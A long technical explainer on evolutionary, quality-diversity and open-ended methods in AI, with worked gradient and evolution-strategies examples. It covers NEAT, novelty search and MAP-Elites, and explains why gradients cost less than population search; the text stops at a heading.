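# Evolutionary and open-ended methods in AI: why gradient-based scaling overtook them and whether they may return

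## Two ways to improve a neural network: trial and selection, or gradients

Evolutionary methods improve an AI system by making many slightly different versions of it, scoring each one, and building the next round from those that scored well. Researchers have used them to search for the numbers inside a neural network, the network's wiring, computer programs, and, more recently, the written instructions that steer a language model. The usual alternative, gradient descent, uses calculus to work out how a small change in each number in the system would affect the score, then changes all the numbers at once. Developers train almost all of today's large AI models this way. Open-ended methods overlap with evolutionary ones and often use the same techniques, but they aim to keep producing new things with no final target.

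A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. A language model, which is a network that predicts how a text continues, can have billions of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists about 1.1 billion weights for the smallest and 379 billion for the largest. Training is the process of finding values for the weights, which are too numerous to set by hand.

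### One gradient step

Gradient descent needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed.

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies the input by w₁ to get a middle value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output. If the input is 2 and the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, then h is 2 and the output is 1. The right answer is 3, so the output is 2 too low, and the loss, measured as the square of the error, is 4.

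The gradient is calculated backwards from the output. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is twice the error, 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so a small increase in the output lowers the loss by about four times as much. The output rises by h = 2 for each unit increase in w₂, so the slope for w₂ is −4 × 2 = −8. The slope for the middle value, h, is −4 × w₂ = −4 × 0.5 = −2. The middle value rises by 2, the input, for each unit increase in w₁, so the slope for w₁ is −2 × 2 = −4. The gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) is therefore (−4, −8).

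This backward calculation is called backpropagation. It saves computation by reusing results, such as the −4 at the output, which served both weights. In a network with a hundred layers, it computes the slopes at each layer from those at the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the slope for every weight.

Gradient descent updates each weight by subtracting its slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ goes from 1 to 1.2 and w₂ from 0.5 to 0.9. The output becomes 2 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 2.16, and the loss drops from 4 to 0.71. Real training repeats this many times over batches of examples.

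Gradient-based training has two limits. Every operation between the weights and the loss must have a usable slope, and a pass-or-fail result, such as whether a program passes its tests, has none. The gradient also gives only the best direction from the current weights. It doesn't show whether very different weights, on the far side of a worse region, would do better.

### One generation

An evolutionary algorithm needs only candidates, a way to alter them, and a score for each, called its fitness. In *Neuroevolution*, an essay published by O'Reilly, the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley explains the process with a simulated robot learning to walk. The experimenter creates a population of, say, 100 networks with random weights and lets each one control the robot in turn. Nearly all of them make the robot flail, but one gets it to limp a little farther than the rest. The algorithm picks that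 network and others like it as parents (selection), copies them with small random changes to the weights (mutation), and tests the copies. Some copies do worse than their parents and some slightly better, and the better ones become the next parents. Many versions also mix the weights of two parents (crossover).

We can run one such generation on the same two-weight network, starting again from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. We make four copies and add a random number, multiplied by 0.1, to each weight of each copy. Fitness is minus the loss, so higher is better, and the average fitness of these four copies is −3.95.

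| Copy | Random draw for (w₁, w₂) | New weights | Output | Loss | Fitness relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0, +1.0 | 1.10, 0.60 | 1.320 | 2.82 | +1.13 |
| B | −1.0, +0.5 | 0.90, 0.55 | 0.990 | 4.04 | −0.09 |
| C | +0.5, −1.5 | 1.05, 0.35 | 0.735 | 5.13 | −1.18 |
| D | −0.5, +0.5 | 0.95, 0.55 | 1.045 | 3.82 | +0.13 |

Plain selection keeps copy A and discards the others. The loss is now 2.82, and A becomes the parent of the next four.

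Evolution strategies (ES) use the same table but discard no copies. For each weight, they multiply every copy's random draw by that copy's relative fitness, add up the products, and divide by the number of copies times the noise scale, here 4 × 0.1. For w₁ the sum is about 0.56 and the result 1.4; for w₂ the sum is about 2.92 and the result 7.3. These results estimate the direction that raises fitness, which backpropagation computed exactly as (4, 8). The estimate is close for w₂ but only about a third of the true value for w₁. A step with the same learning rate of 0.05 moves the weights to 1.070 and 0.865 and lowers the loss to 1.32, which is better than keeping copy A and worse than the exact gradient step.

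A different set of random draws would have given a different estimate. With more copies the errors average out, and the comparison of compute between the methods depends mainly on how many copies a large network needs. The demonstration code in OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) uses 50 copies per generation for 300 generations to adjust three weights.

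*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses nearly the same update for language models: new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ r̂ₙεₙ. Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the random draw for copy n, r̂ₙ is that copy's normalised score, and α is the step size, which includes the division by the noise scale. Researchers normalise the scores either by replacing them with their ranks or by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. The algorithm needs no information about what happens inside the network, so specialists class ES as a zeroth-order method, one that uses only scores, whereas gradient descent is first-order. OpenAI warned that ES has very little to do with biological evolution and is best thought of as optimising a black box that takes in a million numbers and returns one.

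### Reinforcement learning, where the gradient is itself a guess

Reinforcement learning (RL) sits between the two. A system acts, receives a reward, and changes to make the rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, the action is an answer, and the reward comes from a program that checks the answer or a second model that grades it. The reward is usually just a number, with no slope. But the model assigns a probability to every answer it might give, and that probability has a slope in every weight, which RL uses instead. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the update as a product of two factors. One is the direction in weight space that makes a given answer more probable, which backpropagation computes exactly. The other is a number for how good the answer was. Averaging this product over answers gives an update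 that makes good answers more probable.

The exact gradient would average over every answer the model could write, and Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that there are far too many to enumerate. So trainers sample a few answers and use their average as an estimate. Suppose a model solves some problem one time in four, and the trainer samples four answers with a reward of 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one. In about 32 per cent of such groups every answer is wrong, and the model learns nothing from the problem on that round. In the other groups, the estimate depends on which answers were sampled. Lambert adds that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, because scores of 0 and 1 vary more than scores that cluster. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, the group's average reward, from each reward, so that an answer counts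 by how far it was above or below that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm for language models, works this way.

The copies in the table had their average fitness subtracted for the same reason. OpenAI also describes both methods as guess and check, with RL guessing actions and ES guessing parameters, and both have the same objective, expected reward. ES and RL are therefore more evenly matched than ES and gradient descent on an ordinary loss, where the slope can be computed exactly.

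### The stages of training a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. The earlier stages use exact gradients, and the later ones use estimates.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. It then trained on another 1.9 trillion in a stage *K2-Horizon* calls mid-training, which had the same task but more carefully chosen data and much longer documents. In both stages, the correct next token is known, so the loss has an exact gradient for each batch of text.

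Post-training then shapes what the model does with its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the next token in demonstrations of the behaviour its developers want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions and learns from scores. The K2 team ran RL separately in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and combined the weights of the five resulting models into one. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens to fix the merged model's remaining weaknesses. Other developers order these steps differently. Much of the effort to make models behave acceptably also takes place in post-training. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes retraining the weights, often by RL from human feedback, as the most prominent way to align a model with human preferences.

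### Four strands under one name

People often speak of "evolution" in AI as if it were one method, and lump together research with quite different aims.

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to try to find a neural network's weights, its structure or both. Evolution strategies try to improve one set of numbers by averaging over noisy copies of it. They also count as neuroevolution when applied to a network's weights, though they involve little breeding between solutions. Quality-diversity methods try to collect many good solutions that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns a single best one. Open-endedness research tries to build systems whose output stays both novel to an observer and learnable by that observer, a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024).

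A quality-diversity search depends on an archive of past candidates, from which it draws new parents. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, the candidates are game situations rather than networks, and the search uses them to find weaknesses in an AI football team. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, randomly alters stored situations, and archives those in which the team falls furthest short of a reference player. The result is a map of the team's failures across the pitch, whereas a search for the single worst case would have returned only one situation.

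Open-ended systems do not have to be evolutionary either, but many are, because an archive of past inventions is a natural starting point for new ones.

### What "lost out" can mean

Whether evolution lost to gradient-based scaling, and whether it could return, depends on the contest one has in mind.

Evolution strategies (ES) compete with backpropagation as a way to train a network's weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) argues for ES but acknowledges that developers typically use backpropagation to train and fine-tune language models. For ES to return as a way to train weights, a developer would have to choose to perturb and score whole networks at some stage of training. The stage matters because ES would have to replace an exact gradient in pretraining but only a noisy one in reinforcement learning.

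Gradient descent does almost nothing to design a network. As Stanley points out in the O'Reilly essay, it does its best with whatever connections someone gives it. For design, the alternative to evolution is human engineers. The K2 team kept the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from an existing family, Qwen3, and added a few components of its own. Evolution would return as a way to design networks if an evolutionary search made such choices.

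Evolutionary and open-ended methods also form a research programme. Its researchers believe that diversity is worth pursuing for its own sake, that the steps toward a hard goal often look useless at the time, and that a process without a fixed objective may go further than one that has it. The programme declines when it loses researchers, money and attention, and it can recover even if evolution is never again used to train a network's weights. For example, a company might train all its models by backpropagation and still use them, on the same machines, to run an evolutionary search over computer code.

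## The 1990s to 2016: evolved networks, novelty search and quality-diversity

Neuroevolution developed in the 1990s, when a control network might have a few dozen weights and researchers had enough computing power to test thousands of such networks. Backpropagation had no clear lead on control problems. A controller must choose a series of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and nobody can tell it the right action at each moment, so there is no exact gradient to follow. Q-learning, the best-known reinforcement learning method of the time, estimated how much future reward each action would bring in each situation and took the action with the highest estimate. Neuroevolution skipped these estimates and scored each network on how well it controlled the cart.

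In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) gave two reasons to prefer neuroevolution. It works well when a situation has many continuously varying quantities, and an evolved network can have loops that act as memory. They also cited earlier studies in which evolution learned faster than Q-learning to balance a single pole and to control a robot arm. In a companion paper, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies*, they called neuroevolution "currently the strongest method" on pole balancing. The evidence was narrow, since the tasks were small and Miikkulainen's own group had run the comparisons with Q-learning.

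### NEAT: growing the wiring along with the weights

Neuroevolution researchers disagreed about whether evolution should design a network's wiring or only set its weights. In 1996 Cellular Encoding, which evolved both, solved the hardest version of pole balancing. Three years later Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), which left the wiring fixed, solved it with a fifth of the effort. Stanley and Miikkulainen designed NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) to show that evolving the wiring is worthwhile if networks start small and grow only when growth helps. Keeping networks small makes the search easier because each extra weight is another value to optimize.

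NEAT starts with a population of networks, usually 150, that have no hidden units. Every input connects directly to the output with a random weight. Each network's genome lists its connections, giving each one's start and end points, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an identification number.

Most mutations only change weights, but two kinds add structure. One adds a connection with a random weight between two unconnected units. The other inserts a new unit into an existing connection. Suppose input 2 connects to output 4 with a weight of −0.5. NEAT switches that connection off, creates unit 5, and adds a connection from 2 to 5 with a weight of 1 and another from 5 to 4 with a weight of −0.5. The signal passes through almost unchanged, so the new unit does little harm at first, and later mutations can make it useful.

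The identification numbers solve a problem with crossover. Two networks can do the same job with their hidden units in a different order. If one parent has units A, B and C and the other has C, B and A, a child that takes its first two units from the second parent and its third from the first ends up with C, B and C, and has lost A. NEAT avoids this by numbering new connections in the order they appear over the whole search. Children inherit the numbers unchanged, so two connections with the same number descend from the same mutation. When two networks mate, NEAT lines up their connections by number and takes each shared one from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

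New structure also needs time. An extra unit or connection usually lowers fitness until mutation has tuned its weights, and ordinary selection would remove it before then. NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks, using a measure of distance between two genomes:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

E counts the connections in one network that are newer than any in the other, and D counts the remaining connections that only one network has. W̄ is the average difference in weight between the connections they share, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome, though N can be set to 1 for small networks. In most of the experiments, the constants c₁ and c₂ were 1, c₃ was 0.4, and networks more than 3 apart belonged to different species. With N set to 1, two networks with two unshared connections and an average weight difference of 0.5 are 2.2 apart and share a species.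 A third unshared connection would put them 3.2 apart, in different species.

NEAT then gives each species offspring in proportion to the average fitness of its members, so a species gains nothing by being large. A new design competes mainly with networks like itself while its weights improve.

The main test was to balance two poles of different lengths, hinged to the same cart, for 100,000 time steps, or about 30 minutes of simulated time. In the easier version, the network received the positions and velocities of the cart and poles. In the harder version, it received only the positions and had to work out the velocities by remembering earlier positions. The table gives the average number of evaluations (networks tested) each method needed to find a solution.

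| Method | What it evolves | With velocities | Without velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | Weights | 307,200 | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution | Weights | 80,000 | – |
| SANE | Weights of separate neurons | 12,600 | – |
| ESP | Weights of separate neurons | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| Cellular Encoding | Wiring and weights | – | 840,000 |
| NEAT | Wiring and weights | 3,600 | 33,184 |

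On the easier version, the gap between NEAT and ESP was not statistically significant, though NEAT's solutions had at most four hidden units and the fixed networks had ten. On the harder version, NEAT needed about a fifth as many evaluations as ESP. Most of that gap arose because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution, while NEAT never had to restart. Without the restarts, the two methods ran at similar rates. Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute the difference to NEAT's species, which let it pursue several designs at once.

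They also reran the easier task with parts of NEAT removed, and found that growth from a small start mattered far more than crossover. The full method needed 3,600 evaluations, and removing crossover raised that to 5,557. Starting from random wiring raised it to 23,033. With random starting wiring and no species, NEAT needed 25,600 and failed in a quarter of runs. With the wiring fixed from the outset, it failed in 80 per cent of runs and took 30,239 evaluations in the rest.

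### HyperNEAT: evolving a rule for the weights

NEAT stores a separate gene for every connection, so it has to discover each weight separately, which works for a network with ten connections but very badly for one with ten thousand. *Generating Large-Scale Neural Networks Through Discovering Geometric Regularities* (Gauci and Stanley, 2007) introduced HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that generates the weights of a large one. The experimenter gives every neuron in the large network a position on a grid. To set the weight between two neurons, HyperNEAT feeds their coordinates, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), into the small network and uses its output as the weight. The small network contains functions such as sines and bell curves, which make repeating and symmetrical patterns easy to produce. Specialists call this an indirect encoding because the genome holds a rule for the weights rather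 than the weights themselves.

Gauci and Stanley tested it on the simple visual task of finding the centre of the larger of two squares in an 11 × 11 image. The large network had 14,641 possible connections. Successful small networks had 24 connections on average, and they generated 12,827 connections in the large one. A version of NEAT that evolved all 14,641 weights directly did significantly worse, and its solutions did not carry over to positions it had not seen in training. The small networks could also generate the weights for a 55 × 55 version. The resulting networks had 8.3 million connections on average and did the task as well as the originals with no further evolution.

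An evolved network with eight million connections was remarkably large at the time, but the search had adjusted only a couple of dozen connections to produce it. The task also suited the method well, because the same local pattern solves it everywhere in the image.

### Picbreeder and the trouble with fixed goals

The same kind of small network can also produce a picture, by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its brightness. Stanley's group built Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred such pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variants. Visitors could also start from pictures that others had saved. People arrived at recognisable images, including a skull, without having set out to make them.

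The researchers then ran an ordinary evolutionary search with one of these images as a fixed target, scoring each candidate by its resemblance to the target. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley called the results "terrible" even after 30,000 generations. He explained that the skull's ancestors do not look like a skull. Visitors kept them because they were interesting for other reasons, but a search that rewards resemblance discards them. He argued that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the results worse, because it would reject the useful ancestors more reliably.

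Picbreeder's visitors had an easier task, however, because they could stop at any image that appealed to them, and the skull became a target only after someone had found it. They might also have failed if they had set out to breed that particular skull. The experiment is good evidence that selecting for resemblance to a goal can be a bad way to reach it, but much weaker evidence that a search without goals will find any particular thing one wants.

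### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, turned the idea into an algorithm and tested it on a task with a definite goal. They also had earlier work on artificial life in mind. Since the early 1990s, researchers in that field had built simulated worlds with no goal beyond survival, hoping that invention would continue without end as it has on Earth. In Tierra (1992), small programs competed for resources on a virtual computer, and parasites and defences against them evolved. But Tierra and its successors eventually stopped producing much that was new, so Lehman and Stanley proposed rewarding novelty directly.

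Novelty search replaces fitness with a score for how unusual a candidate's behaviour is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures how different two behaviours are. The score is the average distance to these neighbours. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, and one that stops 20, 25 and 30 units away scores 25. Candidates with high enough scores join the archive. The rest is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and Lehman and Stanley used NEAT.

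Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot was steered by a network and had sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In the goal-based version, a robot's fitness was higher the smaller the straight-line distance between its final position and the goal. The novelty version defined a robot's behaviour as its final position and rewarded it for ending up where few robots had ended up before. The harder maze was deceptive because dead ends ran close to the goal and the true route first led away from it.

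| Selection by | Easier maze: runs solved | Harder maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, novelty search was also about three times as fast as rewarding closeness to the goal, taking 18,274 evaluations on average against 56,334. In the harder maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing parents at random, because the population gathered in dead ends where any change made the score worse. Novelty search filled the dead ends too, but after that it gave no more reward for reaching them, and the only unvisited places left were along the real route.

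A fitness function that measured distance along the corridors would have avoided the trap and led the robots straight to the goal, but writing that function requires already knowing the route. The argument for novelty search is therefore strongest where nobody knows the intermediate steps. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious the goal, the less the fitness function reveals about how to reach it.

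The most serious objection is that novelty search depends on the choice of behaviour measure. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", but in further experiments in the harder maze they got good results with a wide range of sensible measures. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, which gives 400 numbers per behaviour, made no significant difference. Nor did most reductions in precision. Even when the measure distinguished only 16 places in the whole maze, the search still succeeded, though it took about three times as long. The search did badly when the measure grouped together places that lead to different parts of the maze. With distance from the goal as the behaviour, a robot in a dead end counted as the same as one at an equal distance on the true route, and the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

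Novelty search also needs a limited space to explore. Removing two outer walls of the maze let robots wander off into empty space and keep scoring for ending up somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-based version in 2, which is not a significant difference. Measuring novelty by the robot's final position had also given the search a strong hint, because where the robot ends up is what matters in a maze. That measure is an obvious choice for a maze, but it's much harder to say which differences between computer programs or conversations are worth collecting.

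In a second test in the same paper, novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots selected for distance. A robot that falls as far forward as possible scores well on distance but is a poor starting point for evolving a gait. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and once most of these have been tried, staying upright is one of the few new behaviours left.

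### MAP-Elites: the best of every kind

Novelty search does not select for quality, so its archive can fill with novel but useless solutions. But if every candidate competes on one score, one type of solution usually takes over. Lehman and Stanley compared this to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears on speed, and proposed that candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) turned this idea into a much simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, which became the standard example of quality-diversity search.

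In MAP-Elites, the user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which the solutions should differ, and divides the range of each feature into steps. This makes a grid in which each cell holds the best solution found so far with that combination of features. The algorithm fills some cells with random solutions, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the solution there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the solution already there. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it.

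Take a search for fast robots, with height and weight as the features and invented numbers for speed. Three random designs start it off. A is short and light with a speed of 4, B is short and light with a speed of 2, and C is tall and heavy with a speed of 1. A and B belong in the same cell, so A stays and B goes. C is very slow, but it is the only tall, heavy design, so it stays. Five rounds might then run like this:

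| Round | Parent | New design | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D: tall, medium | 3 | Cell empty; D goes in |
| 2 | A | E: short, light | 3 | Slower than A; discarded |
| 3 | D | F: tall, heavy | 5 | Replaces C |
| 4 | F | G: short, heavy | 2 | Cell empty; G goes in |
| 5 | D | H: tall, light | 7 | Cell empty; H goes in |

The grid now looks like this:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
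|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | H (7) | D (3) | F (5) |
| Short | A (4) | empty | G (2) |

H, the fastest robot, descends from C, the slowest of the original three. A search that kept only the fastest design would have dropped C at the start and spent all five rounds on variants of A.

Mouret and Clune found this kind of indirect descent in real runs. They evolved networks that took eight pixels as input and had to decide whether both halves of the image contained a particular kind of pattern. MAP-Elites sorted the networks into a grid of 512 × 512 cells by their total connection cost and by how far their wiring divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs per method, it beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search with local competition on all four measures, including the quality of the single best network, which was all the ordinary algorithm optimized.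 The family trees of the best networks often crossed distant parts of the grid. Mouret and Clune posted these results as a preliminary draft and warned that the data might change. None of the rival methods used gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how MAP-Elites would do against backpropagation.

MAP-Elites, like novelty search, has the weakness that someone must choose the features. Its grid also grows quickly as features are added, so six features with ten steps each make a million cells. But MAP-Elites returns a whole collection of solutions, and later searches over computer code and language-model prompts have used such archives.

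### A robot that learned to limp

A six-legged robot best demonstrated why a collection of solutions is useful. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a robot that could recover from damage nobody had planned for. Existing robots tried to diagnose the damage and then look up a prepared response, which fails if the diagnosis is wrong or no response exists.

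Their method works in two stages. In the first, before the robot is in use, MAP-Elites builds a collection of gaits in simulation. Thirty-six numbers describe each gait, and MAP-Elites classifies it by the proportion of time that each of the robot's six legs touches the ground. Each of these six features has five possible values, so the map has 15,625 cells, and the finished map held about 13,000 gaits. Building a map took 40 million simulated trials, or roughly two weeks on one multi-core computer, but the designers need to do it only once per type of robot.

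The second stage starts when the robot detects that it has slowed down. It tries a promising gait from the map, measures its real speed, and revises the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. A slow result for a gait that relies on a broken leg therefore also lowers the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. The robot keeps testing until it finds a gait that reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed the map still predicts.

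Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in several ways and compared its adapted gaits with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives speeds in metres per second, with medians for the adapted gaits.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Adapted gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
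| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to find a working gait. The team ran 240 such experiments, using eight separately built maps. They also tested a robotic arm with joints stuck or out of line in 14 different ways, and it usually recovered in under 30 seconds.

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline, since nobody designed it for a robot with missing legs. Removing the map was a better test. Without it, the same trial-and-error procedure searched directly among the 36 numbers and found no working gaits, which shows that the map made quick recovery possible. The experiment also weakens the objection about choosing features, at least for walking, because six features picked at random from a list of 63 gave broadly the same results.

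### Image recognition in 2012

By the time the robot appeared in *Nature*, most of the field's attention was on networks trained by backpropagation. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one with about 60 million weights in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up.

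The evolved networks of the period were tiny compared with the ImageNet network, in which backpropagation had adjusted all 60 million weights to fit more than a million photographs. The NEAT networks that solved Lehman and Stanley's harder maze had 33 connections on average. HyperNEAT produced a network with 8.3 million connections, about a seventh as many as the ImageNet network, but evolution had tuned only about 24 connections to generate them, and the task was to tell a large square from a small one.

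*Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (Verbancsics and Harguess, 2013) tried HyperNEAT on a much easier image task, recognising handwritten digits. Each run tested 256 candidates in each of 2,500 generations, or 640,000 in all. The evolved networks got 23.9 per cent of new digits right, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Giving them the layout of LeNet-5, a convolutional network designed for this task, raised the figure only to 27.7 per cent. Accuracy rose to 92.1 per cent when evolution was used only for the early layers and backpropagation trained the final ones. LeNet-5 trained entirely by backpropagation had passed 99 per cent in 1998.

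The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, which had far fewer images than the 60,000 that LeNet-5 learned from. Evolution alone scored its candidates on only 300 training images per run. In the combined runs, it scored each candidate on 1,000 images after backpropagation had trained the final layers on 300 others. But Verbancsics and Harguess identify a deeper difficulty with the indirect encoding that let HyperNEAT reach millions of connections. A change to one gene changes weights all over the network, which stopped HyperNEAT from making the small corrections to particular weights that recognising digits needs.

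Neuroevolution had never held a leading position outside its own community, but the 2012 result widened the gap between it and gradient-trained networks. Gauci and Stanley (2010) had written in *Autonomous Evolution of Topographic Regularities in Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroevolution "remains little known" among neural network researchers, even though an evolved draughts player, Blondie24, had reached expert level on a popular internet server. Commercial money followed the gradient-trained networks. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' company in 2013, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, which had trained networks by gradient descent to play Atari games. The work on the robot with its map of gaits dates from the same years, and it used evolution to find thousands of different ways of doing one thing, which the ImageNet network did not attempt.

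## Why a gradient costs less than a population

The gap between the ImageNet network and the evolved networks of its day is mostly due to how much information each method gets from its computation. A backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, and it gives a slope for every weight. Testing a mutated copy gives only one score, however many weights the copy has.

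### The cheap gradient principle

Someone who could only run a network and read off its loss could still estimate how the loss changes with each weight, which is the slope for that weight. They would run the network once, then increase each weight slightly in turn, running the network again each time and noting the change in the loss. With a billion weights this takes a billion and one runs, and the slopes come out slightly wrong. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that a large increase approximates the slope badly, while a tiny one produces a difference so small that rounding errors spoil it.

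Backpropagation needs far fewer operations because the backward pass visits each step of the forward calculation only once. Each multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, plus an addition wherever a value feeds into several later operations. The total is therefore a fixed multiple of the number of operations in the forward pass, however many weights there are.

For a typical layer, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass does two calculations of that size, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. The two passes together therefore take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

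Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle. Baur and Strassen proved the best-known version in 1983, for functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, their result means that computing the gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the usual multiple at two to three and the upper limit at six.

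The backward pass uses extra memory because it needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. Even so, Nesterov (2011) wrote in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that the discovery of this technique seemed to have "destroyed the last arguments for supporting the idea of derivative-free optimization", and that such methods almost disappeared from practice for decades. They survived where old software returned only a score, where memory was short, or where a programmer's time cost more than the computer's. Machine learning libraries now construct the backward pass automatically, so saving programmer time is rarely a reason to use derivative-free methods for neural networks.

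### How noisy an estimate from scores is

Evolution strategies (ES) test all the weights at once, as in the two-weight example. A refined version of that estimate scores each random direction twice, once adding the noise and once subtracting it:

ĝ = (1/N) × Σ εᵢ × [f(w + σεᵢ) − f(w − σεᵢ)] / 2σ

Here f is the fitness, w is the current weights, σ is the noise scale, N is the number of directions, and each εᵢ contains one draw from a standard normal distribution for every weight. Anything that affects both scores equally, such as the difficulty of the test questions, cancels out.

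If σ is small, the difference in scores divided by 2σ is the slope of the fitness along that direction, g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …, where g₁, g₂ and so on are the components of the gradient. Multiplying this sum by ε₁ gives the estimate for the first weight. One term of the estimate is g₁ε₁², which averages to g₁ because ε₁² averages 1. The other terms are g₂ε₂ε₁, g₃ε₃ε₁ and so on, one for every other weight. These average to zero over many directions, but they do not vanish in any one direction, and a network with a billion weights has almost a billion of them.

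The size of the error follows in a few lines. Bell-curve noise looks the same from every angle, so we can turn the axes until the gradient points along one of them, with length G. Along that axis, a single direction contributes Gu², where u is a standard random draw. This has the correct average, G, and a variance of 2G². Along each of the other d − 1 axes, the contribution is Guv, where v is another draw. It should be zero, and it has a variance of G². The total is (d + 1)G², and averaging over N directions divides it by N:

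expected squared error = (d + 1)/N × G²

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove this as part of a more general theorem in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*. The result assumes that the fitness is nearly linear over the distance the noise covers and that the scores contain no extra randomness, so the error is usually larger in practice. The table applies the result to networks of different sizes.

| Network size | Weights | Typical error with 30 directions, as a multiple of the gradient's length | Runs needed to cut the error to a tenth of the gradient's length |
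|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT's average solution to the harder maze | 33 | 1.1 | 6,800 |
| The 2012 ImageNet network | 60 million | 1,400 | 12 billion |
| A small language model | 1 billion | 5,800 | 200 billion |
| The largest K2-Horizon model | 379 billion | 112,000 | 76 trillion |

With a billion weights and 30 directions, the noise in each update is about 5,800 times as long as the signal, so the update is almost at right angles to the direction that raises fitness. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split the update into signal and noise and get a ratio of about 15,000 for a model with seven billion weights.

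A noisy step can still help if it is small. Suppose the fitness curves downwards equally in every direction. The gain from a step grows in proportion to the step size, and the harm from curvature grows with its square. The best step size is therefore smaller than for an exact gradient by a factor of 1 + (d + 1)/N, and progress per step falls by the same factor. In the billion-weight example, each ES step makes about one 33-millionth of the progress of an exact gradient step. It takes 60 runs of the network, whereas the gradient step takes the equivalent of three, so ES needs about 670 million times as much computation to make the same progress. A larger population hardly changes this, because doubling N doubles both the progress and the computation per step.

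### Could a cleverer search avoid the cost?

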